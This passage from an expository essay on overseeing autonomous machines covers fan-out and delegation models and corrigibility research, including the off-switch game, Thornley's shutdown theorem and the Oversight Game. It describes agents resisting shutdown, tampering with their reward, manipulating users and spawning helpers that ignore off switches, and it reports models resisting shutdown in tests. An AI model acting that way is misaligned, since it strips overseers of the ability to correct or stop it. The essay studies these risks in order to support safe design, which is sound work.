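| 10 minutes | 12 | 2, sharing all the robots | 86% | 2.0 minutes |

With six of the original robots, the supervisor is idle about a fifth of the time, yet a robot in trouble still waits nearly three minutes. Doubling the neglect time cuts the wait by more than half if the fleet stays the same size, but lengthens it if the company expands the fleet to 11. The same gain in autonomy can therefore improve or weaken oversight, depending on the size of the fleet.

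Two supervisors who share 12 robots respond faster than two who look after six each, because one can help when the other is busy. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies queueing theory to a similar arrangement in aviation, in which a team of *m* remote pilots shares *N* aircraft. Sharing causes a delay that the table leaves out, because a pilot who takes over an unfamiliar flight needs time to understand its situation. The calculation also treats breakdowns as unrelated. Waits would be much longer if a power failure caused a whole fleet of robotaxis to need help at once.

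Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the neglect time is 10 minutes and the interaction time is 2, a wait of 3 minutes lowers the fan-out from six to three. Part of the wait is spent in a queue, and the rest passes before the supervisor notices that anything is wrong. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones on a mission against air defences. The average delay was 35 seconds for queueing and 264 seconds for problems the supervisor had not noticed. Handling requests faster would have done little to reduce the longer delay.

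The participants used one of four versions of the software. The most automated version put the operator on the loop, with the computer arming and firing the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% for this version and by up to 67% for others. People struggled most with a version that warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which is a good example of a remedy adding to an operator's work. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

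Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, a supervisor could manage four of the original robots instead of six. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula also leaves out false alarms. If every real request comes with a false one that takes a minute to dismiss, each robot needs three minutes of attention per cycle and the limit is again four.

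Interaction time probably rises with fleet size. Olsen and Goodrich expect a supervisor with more robots to spend longer choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing. If interaction time rises from 2 minutes to 2.5 as neglect time doubles from 10 to 20 minutes, the fan-out is nine rather than 11. The supervisor uses some of the attention that autonomy saves to keep track of the larger fleet.

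### Delegating to an agent with different aims

In the fan-out model, the supervisor knows what to do when they reach a robot. Economists study a harder case, in which a *principal*, such as an employer, is responsible for a decision, but an *agent*, such as an employee, knows more about it and wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström began this line of work in 1977. In its central dilemma, as Foerster and Habermacher describe it, a principal who keeps the decision and asks for advice loses information, because the agent has a reason to slant the advice, while one who delegates the decision loses control.

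A small example shows how large these losses can be. A warehouse manager knows exactly how much stock the company should order for next week. Head office knows only that the right amount, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, measured in thousands of tonnes. Customers blame the manager for shortages, so the manager always wants to order *b* = 0.2 more than *θ*. Head office's loss is the square of the difference between the order and *θ*.

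If head office decides alone, it does best by ordering 0.5 every week, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. If the manager decides freely, the order is always 0.2 too high, so the average squared error is *b*², or 0.040.

Head office can do better by letting the manager choose any amount up to a cap of 1 − *b*, which is 0.8. There are two cases:

- When *θ* is below 0.6, the manager orders 0.2 too much, as before. This happens 60% of the time, with a loss of 0.04, and adds 0.024 to the average.
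- When *θ* is above 0.6, the manager wants more than the cap allows and orders 0.8. The error runs evenly from 0.2 too much to 0.2 too little, so its average square is *b*²/3, or about 0.0133. This happens 40% of the time and adds about 0.005.

The total is about 0.029. For any *b* up to one half, the same steps give *b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b* × *b*²/3, which simplifies to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The best cap is 0.8 because the right amount averages 0.8 in the weeks when the manager reaches the cap. A higher cap would allow more over-ordering, and a lower one would cause too many shortages.

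Head office could also ask the manager for advice and then decide for itself. But if it believed an exact report, the manager would overstate *θ* by 0.2, and if it always subtracted 0.2, the manager would overstate *θ* by more. In the standard model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the manager can credibly say only whether *θ* is below or above 0.1. Head office then orders 0.05 or 0.55. A manager who knows that *θ* is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway between the two orders, and so has no reason to lie. The loss is 0.061.

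| Who decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Head office, without advice | 0.083 |
| Head office, after hearing the manager's advice | 0.061 |
| The manager, without a limit | 0.040 |
| The manager, up to a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |

Bounded autonomy does better here than full autonomy or none, but some loss remains as long as the manager's aims differ from head office's. If *b* is 0.1, the loss with the best cap is about 0.009. In this model, the loss comes from the difference in aims combined with head office's ignorance of *θ*, not from the manager's independence alone. A program that placed the orders could have the same bias if its developers had penalised shortages more heavily than surpluses.

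*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate a decision rather than ask the agent for advice, unless their conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the warehouse example, free delegation is better when *b* is below about 0.29, which is also the standard deviation of *θ*. The less head office knows about the right order, the more bias it should tolerate. Delegation can therefore be best even when the principal knows that the agent will misuse some of the freedom.

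Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The cap, which did help, works differently because head office sets it in advance and sticks to it whatever the manager proposes. A manager who faces a veto can choose a proposal that is just acceptable, and head office learns less about *θ* from such a proposal. A final human veto is therefore not always better than a fixed limit.

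The advantage of delegation over advice also depends on what the agent knows. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that advice becomes better than delegation if the principal can make the agent's information less precise. Warehouse managers who see only rough sales figures, for example, have less room to slant the details of their advice.

### The right to decide and effective control

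In the warehouse example, head office can choose whether to delegate, but in practice a principal may keep the right to decide and still lose control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions.

In their model, an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one, and the principal may investigate too. The principal chooses the best project after learning enough to identify it, overruling the agent if necessary, but approves the agent's recommendation after learning nothing, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. In the second case, the agent has real authority without formal authority.

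Let *E* be the chance that the principal becomes informed and *e* the chance that the agent does. The agent has real authority when only the agent is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If both chances are 0.8, the agent decides 16% of the time. If the principal takes on so many other duties that *E* falls to 0.1, the agent decides 72% of the time. The principal still has the same right to overrule the agent but can seldom use it well.

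In this way, more machines or more output per supervisor can turn real oversight into nominal oversight. Approving without checking may be the most sensible use of too little time, so this can happen even when the supervisor isn't lazy. For example, a software engineer may have to approve more AI-written code than anyone could read. Deimen and Szalay go further. In their model, the uninformed party takes advice at face value, and the informed party gets its way no matter who has formal authority.

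Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can investigate a product only after the agent has proposed it, and investigating delays sales. The shorter the product's life, the less the principal investigates before approving it, and a principal who trusts the agent enough does best not to investigate at all. Lack of time can therefore reduce the principal's control even when every product needs the principal's approval.

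Aghion and Tirole also show that a company can benefit from overloading its managers. An overloaded manager cannot easily interfere, and employees work harder to find good projects if they expect nobody to overrule them. This benefit applies poorly to machines, because a program does not ordinarily search less thoroughly after a person rejects its last proposal. A company that overloads the people supervising its machines may therefore lose control without gaining initiative.

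The principal's weakness in the basic model also depends on the assumption that the agent's recommendation is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one project would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that the proposal is not that project. This works only if the principal can verify the proof. An engineer who cannot follow a program's whole plan for a chemical plant might still demand proof that the pressure will stay below a safe limit, and so keep real authority over the worst outcomes.

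The principal can also let the agent act first and stop the project later, which Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation". Stopping is worthwhile only when it prevents a loss larger than its cost. If reversing a decision costs £10,000, the principal will leave an £8,000 mistake alone, but if better tools cut the cost to £1,000, the principal will correct it. The lower cost gives the principal more control without adding an approval step or reducing the agent's autonomy when it acts.

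### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A supervisor who knows what is wrong also needs a suitable response. In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in his *law of requisite variety*. Roughly, to hold a result steady, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances that could affect that result.

Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and should point to 0. A disturbance can leave it at any of the six. The supervisor can turn it back by 0, 2 or 4 places. This returns it to 0 from positions 0, 2 and 4, but from 1, 3 and 5 the supervisor can bring it to 1 but not to 0. Six disturbances and three responses leave at least 6/3 = 2 possible results. To return the dial to 0 every time, the supervisor would need six responses. In general, *d* disturbances and *r* responses leave at least *d*/*r* results, provided that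 no response gives the same result for two different disturbances.

People can sometimes control a machine more complex than they are, because a single response may produce the same result for every disturbance. If a reset button returns a dial to 0 from any position, the supervisor needs no other response. An emergency stop on a factory robot works in much the same way, since one command halts the robot even though it may be able to fail in thousands of ways.

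A single command is not enough when stopping is dangerous. A pilot in flight needs different responses to an engine fire and a frozen speed sensor, and cannot halt the aircraft in either case. But the law applies to the whole control system, including the autopilot and the checklists, so it doesn't require a person to match a machine's complexity unaided.

Wiener's point about timely information applies here too, because someone who cannot see the dial does not know whether to turn it back by 2 or by 4. Complexity makes a machine harder to steer precisely than to stop, but it can prevent both by hiding the fault.

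### Known bias, stable aims and enforceable limits

The good result for bounded delegation depends on head office knowing the manager's bias. Suppose it sets the cap at 0.8 because it believes *b* is 0.2, but *b* is actually 0.4. The average loss is then 0.088, worse than ordering 0.5 every week without asking anyone. The cap also doesn't help if the manager instead orders 0.2 too little, because the order never exceeds it and the average loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap.

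Head office could estimate the bias by comparing past orders with sales, but the estimate is useful only if the manager's aims stay the same. A new bonus scheme, or an update to a program that places the orders, could change them. Past records may then make head office too confident in a cap that no longer fits. Estimates of neglect time can also become unreliable if the robots move to a harder environment. Olsen and Wood found that robots needed help sooner when there were more obstacles.

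Finally, the cap has to be enforceable. Head office can enforce a limit on order size by counting deliveries, but a manager with a limit on each order might place two. A rule against "harmful" orders would be even harder to enforce, because somebody would have to decide which orders are harmful, and the manager knows more about that than head office does. The manager in the model also cannot change the cap. An agent that could raise its own limit, or prevent head office from enforcing it, would have a reason to do so whenever the limit kept it from getting the result it wanted.

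## Models of a machine that may resist correction

The delegation models assumed that an agent could not change its own limits. A program that runs a company's ordering system might be able to change its limits, including the switch that turns it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term *corrigible* for the property people would want in such a machine. A corrigible AI system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist one.

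If shutting down a delivery-planning program on Wednesday would stop Thursday's parcels from arriving, avoiding the shutdown would help the program achieve its goal. Staying in operation helps with most goals that take time to reach, so philosophers call it an *instrumentally convergent* goal, meaning one that helps with many different final goals.

In the passage that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote, Soares and colleagues list four things that a corrigible agent should do:

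- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are broken
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

Designers can compensate the agent for a shutdown. If the delivery program expects 10 points from continuing, they can award it 10 points when someone turns it off, so that it gains nothing by resisting. This method, called *utility indifference*, removes the incentive to control the shutdown button. But according to Carey and Everitt, the agent still has no reason to maintain equipment that is useful only during a shutdown, or to avoid creating helper programs that ignore the button. A later variant solves the problem of helper programs but gives the agent no reason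 to keep people properly informed. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal had met all their criteria, and Carey and Everitt reached the same conclusion in 2023.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

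Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot compares three values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot therefore leaves the switch alone and needs no compensation. But if the person gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, deferring is worth 7(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 7 − 13*p*. This is more than 1 only while *p* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

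| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

A robot that is more confident in its action has less reason to obey an order to stop, because it should consider the order more likely to be a mistake. Suppose the person giving the orders errs 10% of the time. A robot that is 70% sure of its action should expect about one stop order in five to be a mistake, so obeying is worthwhile. If it is 95% sure, it should expect about two in three to be mistakes, and it expects to do more good by ignoring them.

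If the robot's confidence is justified, the person loses control but gets better results on average. But a robot that is certain an action is worth +10 when its true value is −20 will ignore a correct order to stop. Carey and Everitt object to the whole approach because inaccurate starting beliefs can prevent people from using instructions to correct the errors that matter most.

Some uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer to a fallible person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same in a version where the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. But uncertainty is not sufficient, because the robot at 95% is uncertain and still stops deferring to a person who errs one time in ten. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that a very uncertain robot has a strong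 incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful.

The basic game also assumes that asking has no downside. If the person never makes mistakes, asking is worth 6 to the robot when it is 70% confident but only 0.2 when it is 99% confident. If a busy supervisor's time is worth more than 0.2, even a perfectly cooperative robot should act without asking when it is 99% confident.

### Thornley's shutdown theorem

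The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is trying to help. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what follows from more general assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out six of them. In plain words:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
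3. It prefers a higher chance of the result it likes better.
4. It does not mind a shift of probability between results that it finds equally good.
5. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens as a result.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. An agent that expects 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down would average 5, 9 and 1 points, so it tries to prevent the shutdown. If it instead expects to lose 10 points by running, it tries to cause the shutdown. Thornley proved that an agent meeting the six conditions will reliably interfere, either to prevent or to cause shutdown, whenever it prefers one result to the other. Even a slight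 preference is enough, because the sixth condition assumes that interfering does not itself lower the agent's score.

Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference about when it is shut down. A *POST* agent has "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens from start to shutdown. It prefers five coins in an hour to three coins in an hour, but has no preference between any one-hour trajectory and any two-hour trajectory. Suppose the effort of blocking the shutdown button loses the agent one coin. It would then end a trajectory of any length with one coin fewer, so it has a reason not to block the button.

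A POST agent's lack of preference differs from utility indifference. An agent that values three coins in one hour and three coins in two hours exactly equally will prefer the longer run if it can get a fourth coin in the second hour. A POST agent has no preference between the two runs even if the longer one offers 400 coins. In work that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length while choosing between lengths almost at random. The experiment shows that training can produce this pattern in a small, fully specified world, but an agent on a grid has few of the opportunities for interference that an agent on an office network would have.

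### Obedience ranked above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, obtained a negative result about agents that maximise a single running total of reward. It concerns environments with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is zero forever
- a way to tamper with the reward, so that every later step pays more than twice the highest ordinary reward
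- some states that people consider catastrophic but that the agent's reward function scores as positive.

No reward function makes such an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of this kind. If continuing has a positive expected value, the agent prefers it to shutdown, which has a value of zero, and tampering yields more reward than honest work. The result depends heavily on the assumptions about tampering and catastrophe. An agent with no access to its reward may behave perfectly well, so the theorem is a reason not to rely on one reward function everywhere, rather than a prediction about every machine.

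Nayebi avoids the result by giving the agent five goals in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The goals are weighted so that lower ones cannot outweigh higher ones. In a simplified version with only the first and last goals, suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the agent scores +10 for waiting for approval and −10 for not waiting. Acting without approval then lowers the agent's score on the first goal by 20 points and can raise its score on the task by at most 2.

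Under these weights, the best policy in a single decision is to wait for approval whenever waiting is possible, no matter how often the person makes mistakes. This policy also avoids a strange effect that Garber and colleagues (2025) found in a version of the off-switch game where the two players have different information. In that version, telling the person more could make the robot less willing to wait.

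However, an agent that waits for approval before every action is only at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Nayebi's theorem shows that a capable machine can be corrigible, but it doesn't show this for an autonomous machine.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that take many steps, learn their goals imperfectly and create other agents, but under severe conditions. Let α₁ to α₅ be the five weights in descending order, *B* the largest task reward, and *γ* the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

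2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅) × *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, the expression is larger than 8α₄ × *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. An agent this short-sighted gives little weight to next week's results, so the theorem has little relevance to agents with long-term plans, which have the most to gain from avoiding shutdown.

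The weights also protect people only while they stay unchanged, and someone who hacks the agent could change them. Nayebi therefore asks whether inspectors could check an altered agent. No procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because one could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether a program will finish for every possible program, which is known as the halting problem. Inspectors can still check what an agent does over a limited number of steps, or allow only designs that are simple enough to verify.

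### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the logic of Thornley's theorem but denies that it supports predictions of catastrophe without further assumptions. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, but a request gives the agent evidence that continuing may be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to interfering with the button after a request, which contradicts the theorem's sixth assumption.

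The off-switch game gives this reply some support. A robot that is 99.9% sure its action is worth +10, and sees a 0.1% chance of a loss of 20, stops deferring once the person errs more than 0.2% of the time. If the possible loss is 2,000, it continues to defer up to an error rate of about 17%. A large possible loss can make even a confident machine respond to a warning, provided the machine recognises that loss and counts it as heavily as people do. The reply is weaker for ordinary faults, which are most of what supervisors have to correct.

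Thorstad also criticises the inference that behaviour is likely because it would be useful for many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Machines may likewise have several goals. Anyone who predicts that they will resist shutdown whatever the consequences has to argue that such other goals will be absent or too weak to stop them. His argument does not settle whether developers can reliably give machines those goals.

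Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If the agent is sufficiently patient, each function that favours shutdown in a new situation has a counterpart for every state to which the agent can keep returning, and that counterpart favours that state instead. The chance that the agent favours shutdown is therefore at most a half if there is one such state, and at most a tenth if there are nine. Thorstad replies that training does carry over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it does not show how well lessons about shutdown carry over.

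Direct evidence is still limited. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance in most cases. He notes that the most detailed of these tests involved no serious harm, so it provides little evidence about whether machines would resist or comply in a catastrophe.

### Whether the cost of safety is the trade-off

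Thorstad also objects that the remedies reduce performance, a loss he calls a "safety tax". Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run. An agent trained to choose each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, and the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues' main measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for whichever length it chose. Thorstad notes that they acknowledge the problem.

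A POST agent can work all day without anyone's approval and still leave the button alone, so its lower performance is not a loss of autonomy. It gives up pursuing gains that depend on running longer. People can recover some of those gains by deciding themselves how long it should run, but this takes their time, and they may not know that 100 coins are available. If they insist on full performance with no extra work, they have to let the agent care about how long it runs, which again gives it a reason to resist shutdown. The trade-off is then between performance, human effort and controllability.

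Oversight does directly reduce the autonomy of Nayebi's agent, because every action has to wait for a person. The loss is small for a program that makes one large payment a day, but one that makes thousands of small decisions an hour would either overload its supervisor or spend most of its time waiting.

### Obedience and a vigilant person

A machine that always obeys can still do harm if nobody tells it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore define control as a property of the machine and the person together. Their definition of *shutdown instructability* has three parts:

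- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse on average than stopping. The agent must not undermine this.
- *Caution*: on average, shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off than a neutral starting point.

The last condition prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. An agent that takes over a hospital's power supply might obey every order and still be safe from shutdown, because no sensible person would order it to shut down.

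Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does not harm people on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and the caution condition ensures that stopping is acceptable. Obedience alone cannot guarantee this result. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible, and his guarantee of benefit also requires vigilance and caution.

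Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, in which an agent shuts down whenever it should, whatever the person's instructions. Their example is a chatbot with a user who may or may not want the conversation to continue. One version manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If it has correctly worked out what the user wants, it still stops at the right times, so the user gets a good result but has no control. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite of what they asked.

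One test of control is whether an agent is *non-obstructive*, meaning that people would do at least as well with it as they would if it were shut down, even after their values and instructions changed. An agent passes this test for all changes that do not make the person less vigilant if and only if the agent is obedient and the person is vigilant. A shutdown-aligned agent can fail the test.

Shutdown instructability requires somebody to watch the agent constantly, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. Shutdown alignment needs less watching, but people then depend on the machine's understanding of their values. The proof also requires that the person be certain to stay vigilant, whereas Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators took over four minutes on average to notice some problems. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that satisfies their definition, but it needs an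 accurate account of the person's values to judge vigilance and caution. They admit that designers with such an account could simply build a machine to pursue those values, which would make instructions much less useful.

### The Oversight Game

Constant supervision would be unnecessary if an agent could learn when to ask and its human supervisor could learn when to check. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a repeated choice. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent decides whether to act or ask, and at the same moment the supervisor decides whether to trust or oversee. The supervisor can replace or stop the action only if the agent asks and the supervisor oversees.

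The person therefore cannot override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this assumption to represent highly autonomous systems for which forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The assumption makes safety depend entirely on whether the agent chooses to ask.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting at some step. If the switch benefits the agent, it does not harm the person, provided that two conditions hold:

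- The game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that one shared quantity tracks both players' incentives. When either player changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the shared quantity.
- The person gets no separate benefit from more frequent requests. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden* condition.

The proof is short. If acting benefits the agent, the shared quantity rises, and the person's payoff rises by the same amount plus a remainder that the ask-burden condition prevents from being negative. The result is valid but depends heavily on its conditions. In the simplest case that satisfies them, the agent and the person have identical rewards, so anything that helps one helps the other. The ask-burden condition also excludes people who benefit from being involved, such as Bainbridge's operators, who need practice to keep their skills.

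Small differences in aims weaken the guarantee, because the losses they allow at each step can add up over a long run. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most *κ* per step, the person can lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the agent switches to acting alone. With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, that is 40 points.

In the second theorem, both players receive the same reward, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. If any safe way of playing exists, there is a safe one with the smallest oversight penalty, and neither player can reduce that penalty alone without risking an unsafe action. Someone must first specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. For unfamiliar tasks, this may be as hard as overseeing the agent.

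The theorem also does not guarantee that the players will find the safe solution. Overman and Bayati's first experiment used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For one action that is certain to be unsafe, ignoring later steps and other small charges, the shared payoffs are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −50 (unsafe action) | −50.1 (unsafe action) |
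| **Agent asks** | −50.1 (unsafe action) | −0.2 (person prevents it) |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But if the person always trusts, the agent gains nothing by asking and loses 0.1, and if the agent never asks, the person gains nothing by overseeing and loses 0.1. Acting and trusting is therefore also stable, even though it is disastrous. Real oversight could come to exist in name only in the same way, without any conflict of aims.

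In the experiment, the players avoided this trap. An agent had learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated person could recognise immediate danger but did not know the route, and chose a safe move at random when overseeing a request. Both players intervened about half the time at the start of training, so they had many chances to discover the benefit of intervening together. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell to 28%.

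The main test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one, a user asks it to make a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the person. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing, and repeated the training ten times.

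The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The average reward in the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. These figures suggest an agent can learn to ask selectively, at least when its rewards penalise both harm and unnecessary questions.

The results are much weaker evidence about human oversight, because no human took part. The model that simulated the person shared the agent's reward, did not get tired and had no other agents to supervise. The researchers had also marked which steps were risky, and joint oversight always led to a safe next step. Each scenario contained two or three decision points on average, but a person supervising hundreds of such tasks could still face more questions than they had time to consider.

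### The assumption that separates conflict from compatibility

Thornley's theorem and Nayebi's negative result show a conflict between autonomy and oversight for agents that don't value human correction for its own sake. The designs that avoid this conflict change what the agent values or what it learns from people, and they differ widely in how much autonomy they leave the agent.

| Model | Why the agent accepts correction | What it can do without approval |
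|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | An order to stop is evidence about what people want | Act alone if it is confident enough or people err too often |
| Thornley's POST agent | It has no preference about how long it runs | Act alone, but not pursue gains by extending its run |
| Nayebi's ranked goals | Obedience always outweighs the task | Almost nothing, if a person is available to approve |
| Oversight Game | It shares the costs of harm and of supervision | Act alone at steps where asking is not worth the cost |

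A designer could combine these ingredients. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safety needs versions of the first three. "Non-Archimedean" describes a ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for losing a higher one.

Whether an agent in these models has a reason to resist correction therefore depends on its goals and beliefs rather than its degree of autonomy. An agent that needs approval for every action can still have a reason to mislead the person who gives it. Taking away its autonomy reduces its opportunities to resist, but the reason remains until its designers change its goals or how it responds to people's instructions.

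## What experiments on human supervisors found

A machine that accepts correction is safe only if somebody notices when to correct it. Carey and Everitt assume a vigilant supervisor in their proof, but Bainbridge's argument implies that automation erodes the skills that supervisor needs. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s by asking people to supervise an automated system and then making the system fail.

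In a typical experiment, volunteers run something like a simulated process plant. In one condition they do everything by hand. In others a computer diagnoses faults for them, or also chooses a repair and carries it out. The computer works well for a while and then breaks down without warning, and the volunteers have to do the whole task themselves. Researchers compare the conditions on up to four measures:

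- *Routine performance*: how well the person and the machine do the task together while the automation works.
- *Manual recovery*: how well the person does the same task after the automation fails.
- *Workload*: how demanding the person finds the task, or how well they manage a second task at the same time.
- *Situation awareness*: how well the person understands what is happening and what will happen next. Researchers may freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask for the current readings. They may also count errors that suggest poor awareness, such as following wrong advice from the computer.

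In an experiment, researchers decide who works with which system, so a difference between conditions can show how automation affects people. Accident records are less able to isolate this effect, because the jobs that companies automate most may also differ from other jobs in difficulty or danger.

People who have been supervising automation often take over badly when it stops, which psychologists call the *out-of-the-loop effect*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students do the same task at five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. With more automation, the students recovered less well after a failure and had a poorer grasp of the situation, although their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Endsley and Kiris suggested intermediate automation as the best compromise.

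### The lumberjack effect

Later experiments gave mixed results, and many were too small to settle the matter alone. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague in 2014, covering 18 experiments. They expected more automation to improve performance while it worked, but to make the drop worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

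Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance. Two conditions tied on performance if the difference between them was not statistically significant. *Kendall's tau* then measures how well the two rankings agree, from +1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal. With no ties in the ranking by automation,

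τ = (*C* − *D*)/√(*P* × *U*)

where *P* is the number of pairs of conditions and *U* is the number of pairs that do not tie on performance. *C* counts the pairs in which the more automated condition did better, and *D* counts those in which it did worse.

Endsley and Kiris's experiment had five conditions, which make 10 pairs. If recovery was significantly worse with more automation in seven pairs and tied in the other three, tau is −7/√(10 × 7), or −.837. The meta-analysis gives the same value for manual recovery in that experiment. The overall result for each measure is the average across experiments.

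| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual recovery | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

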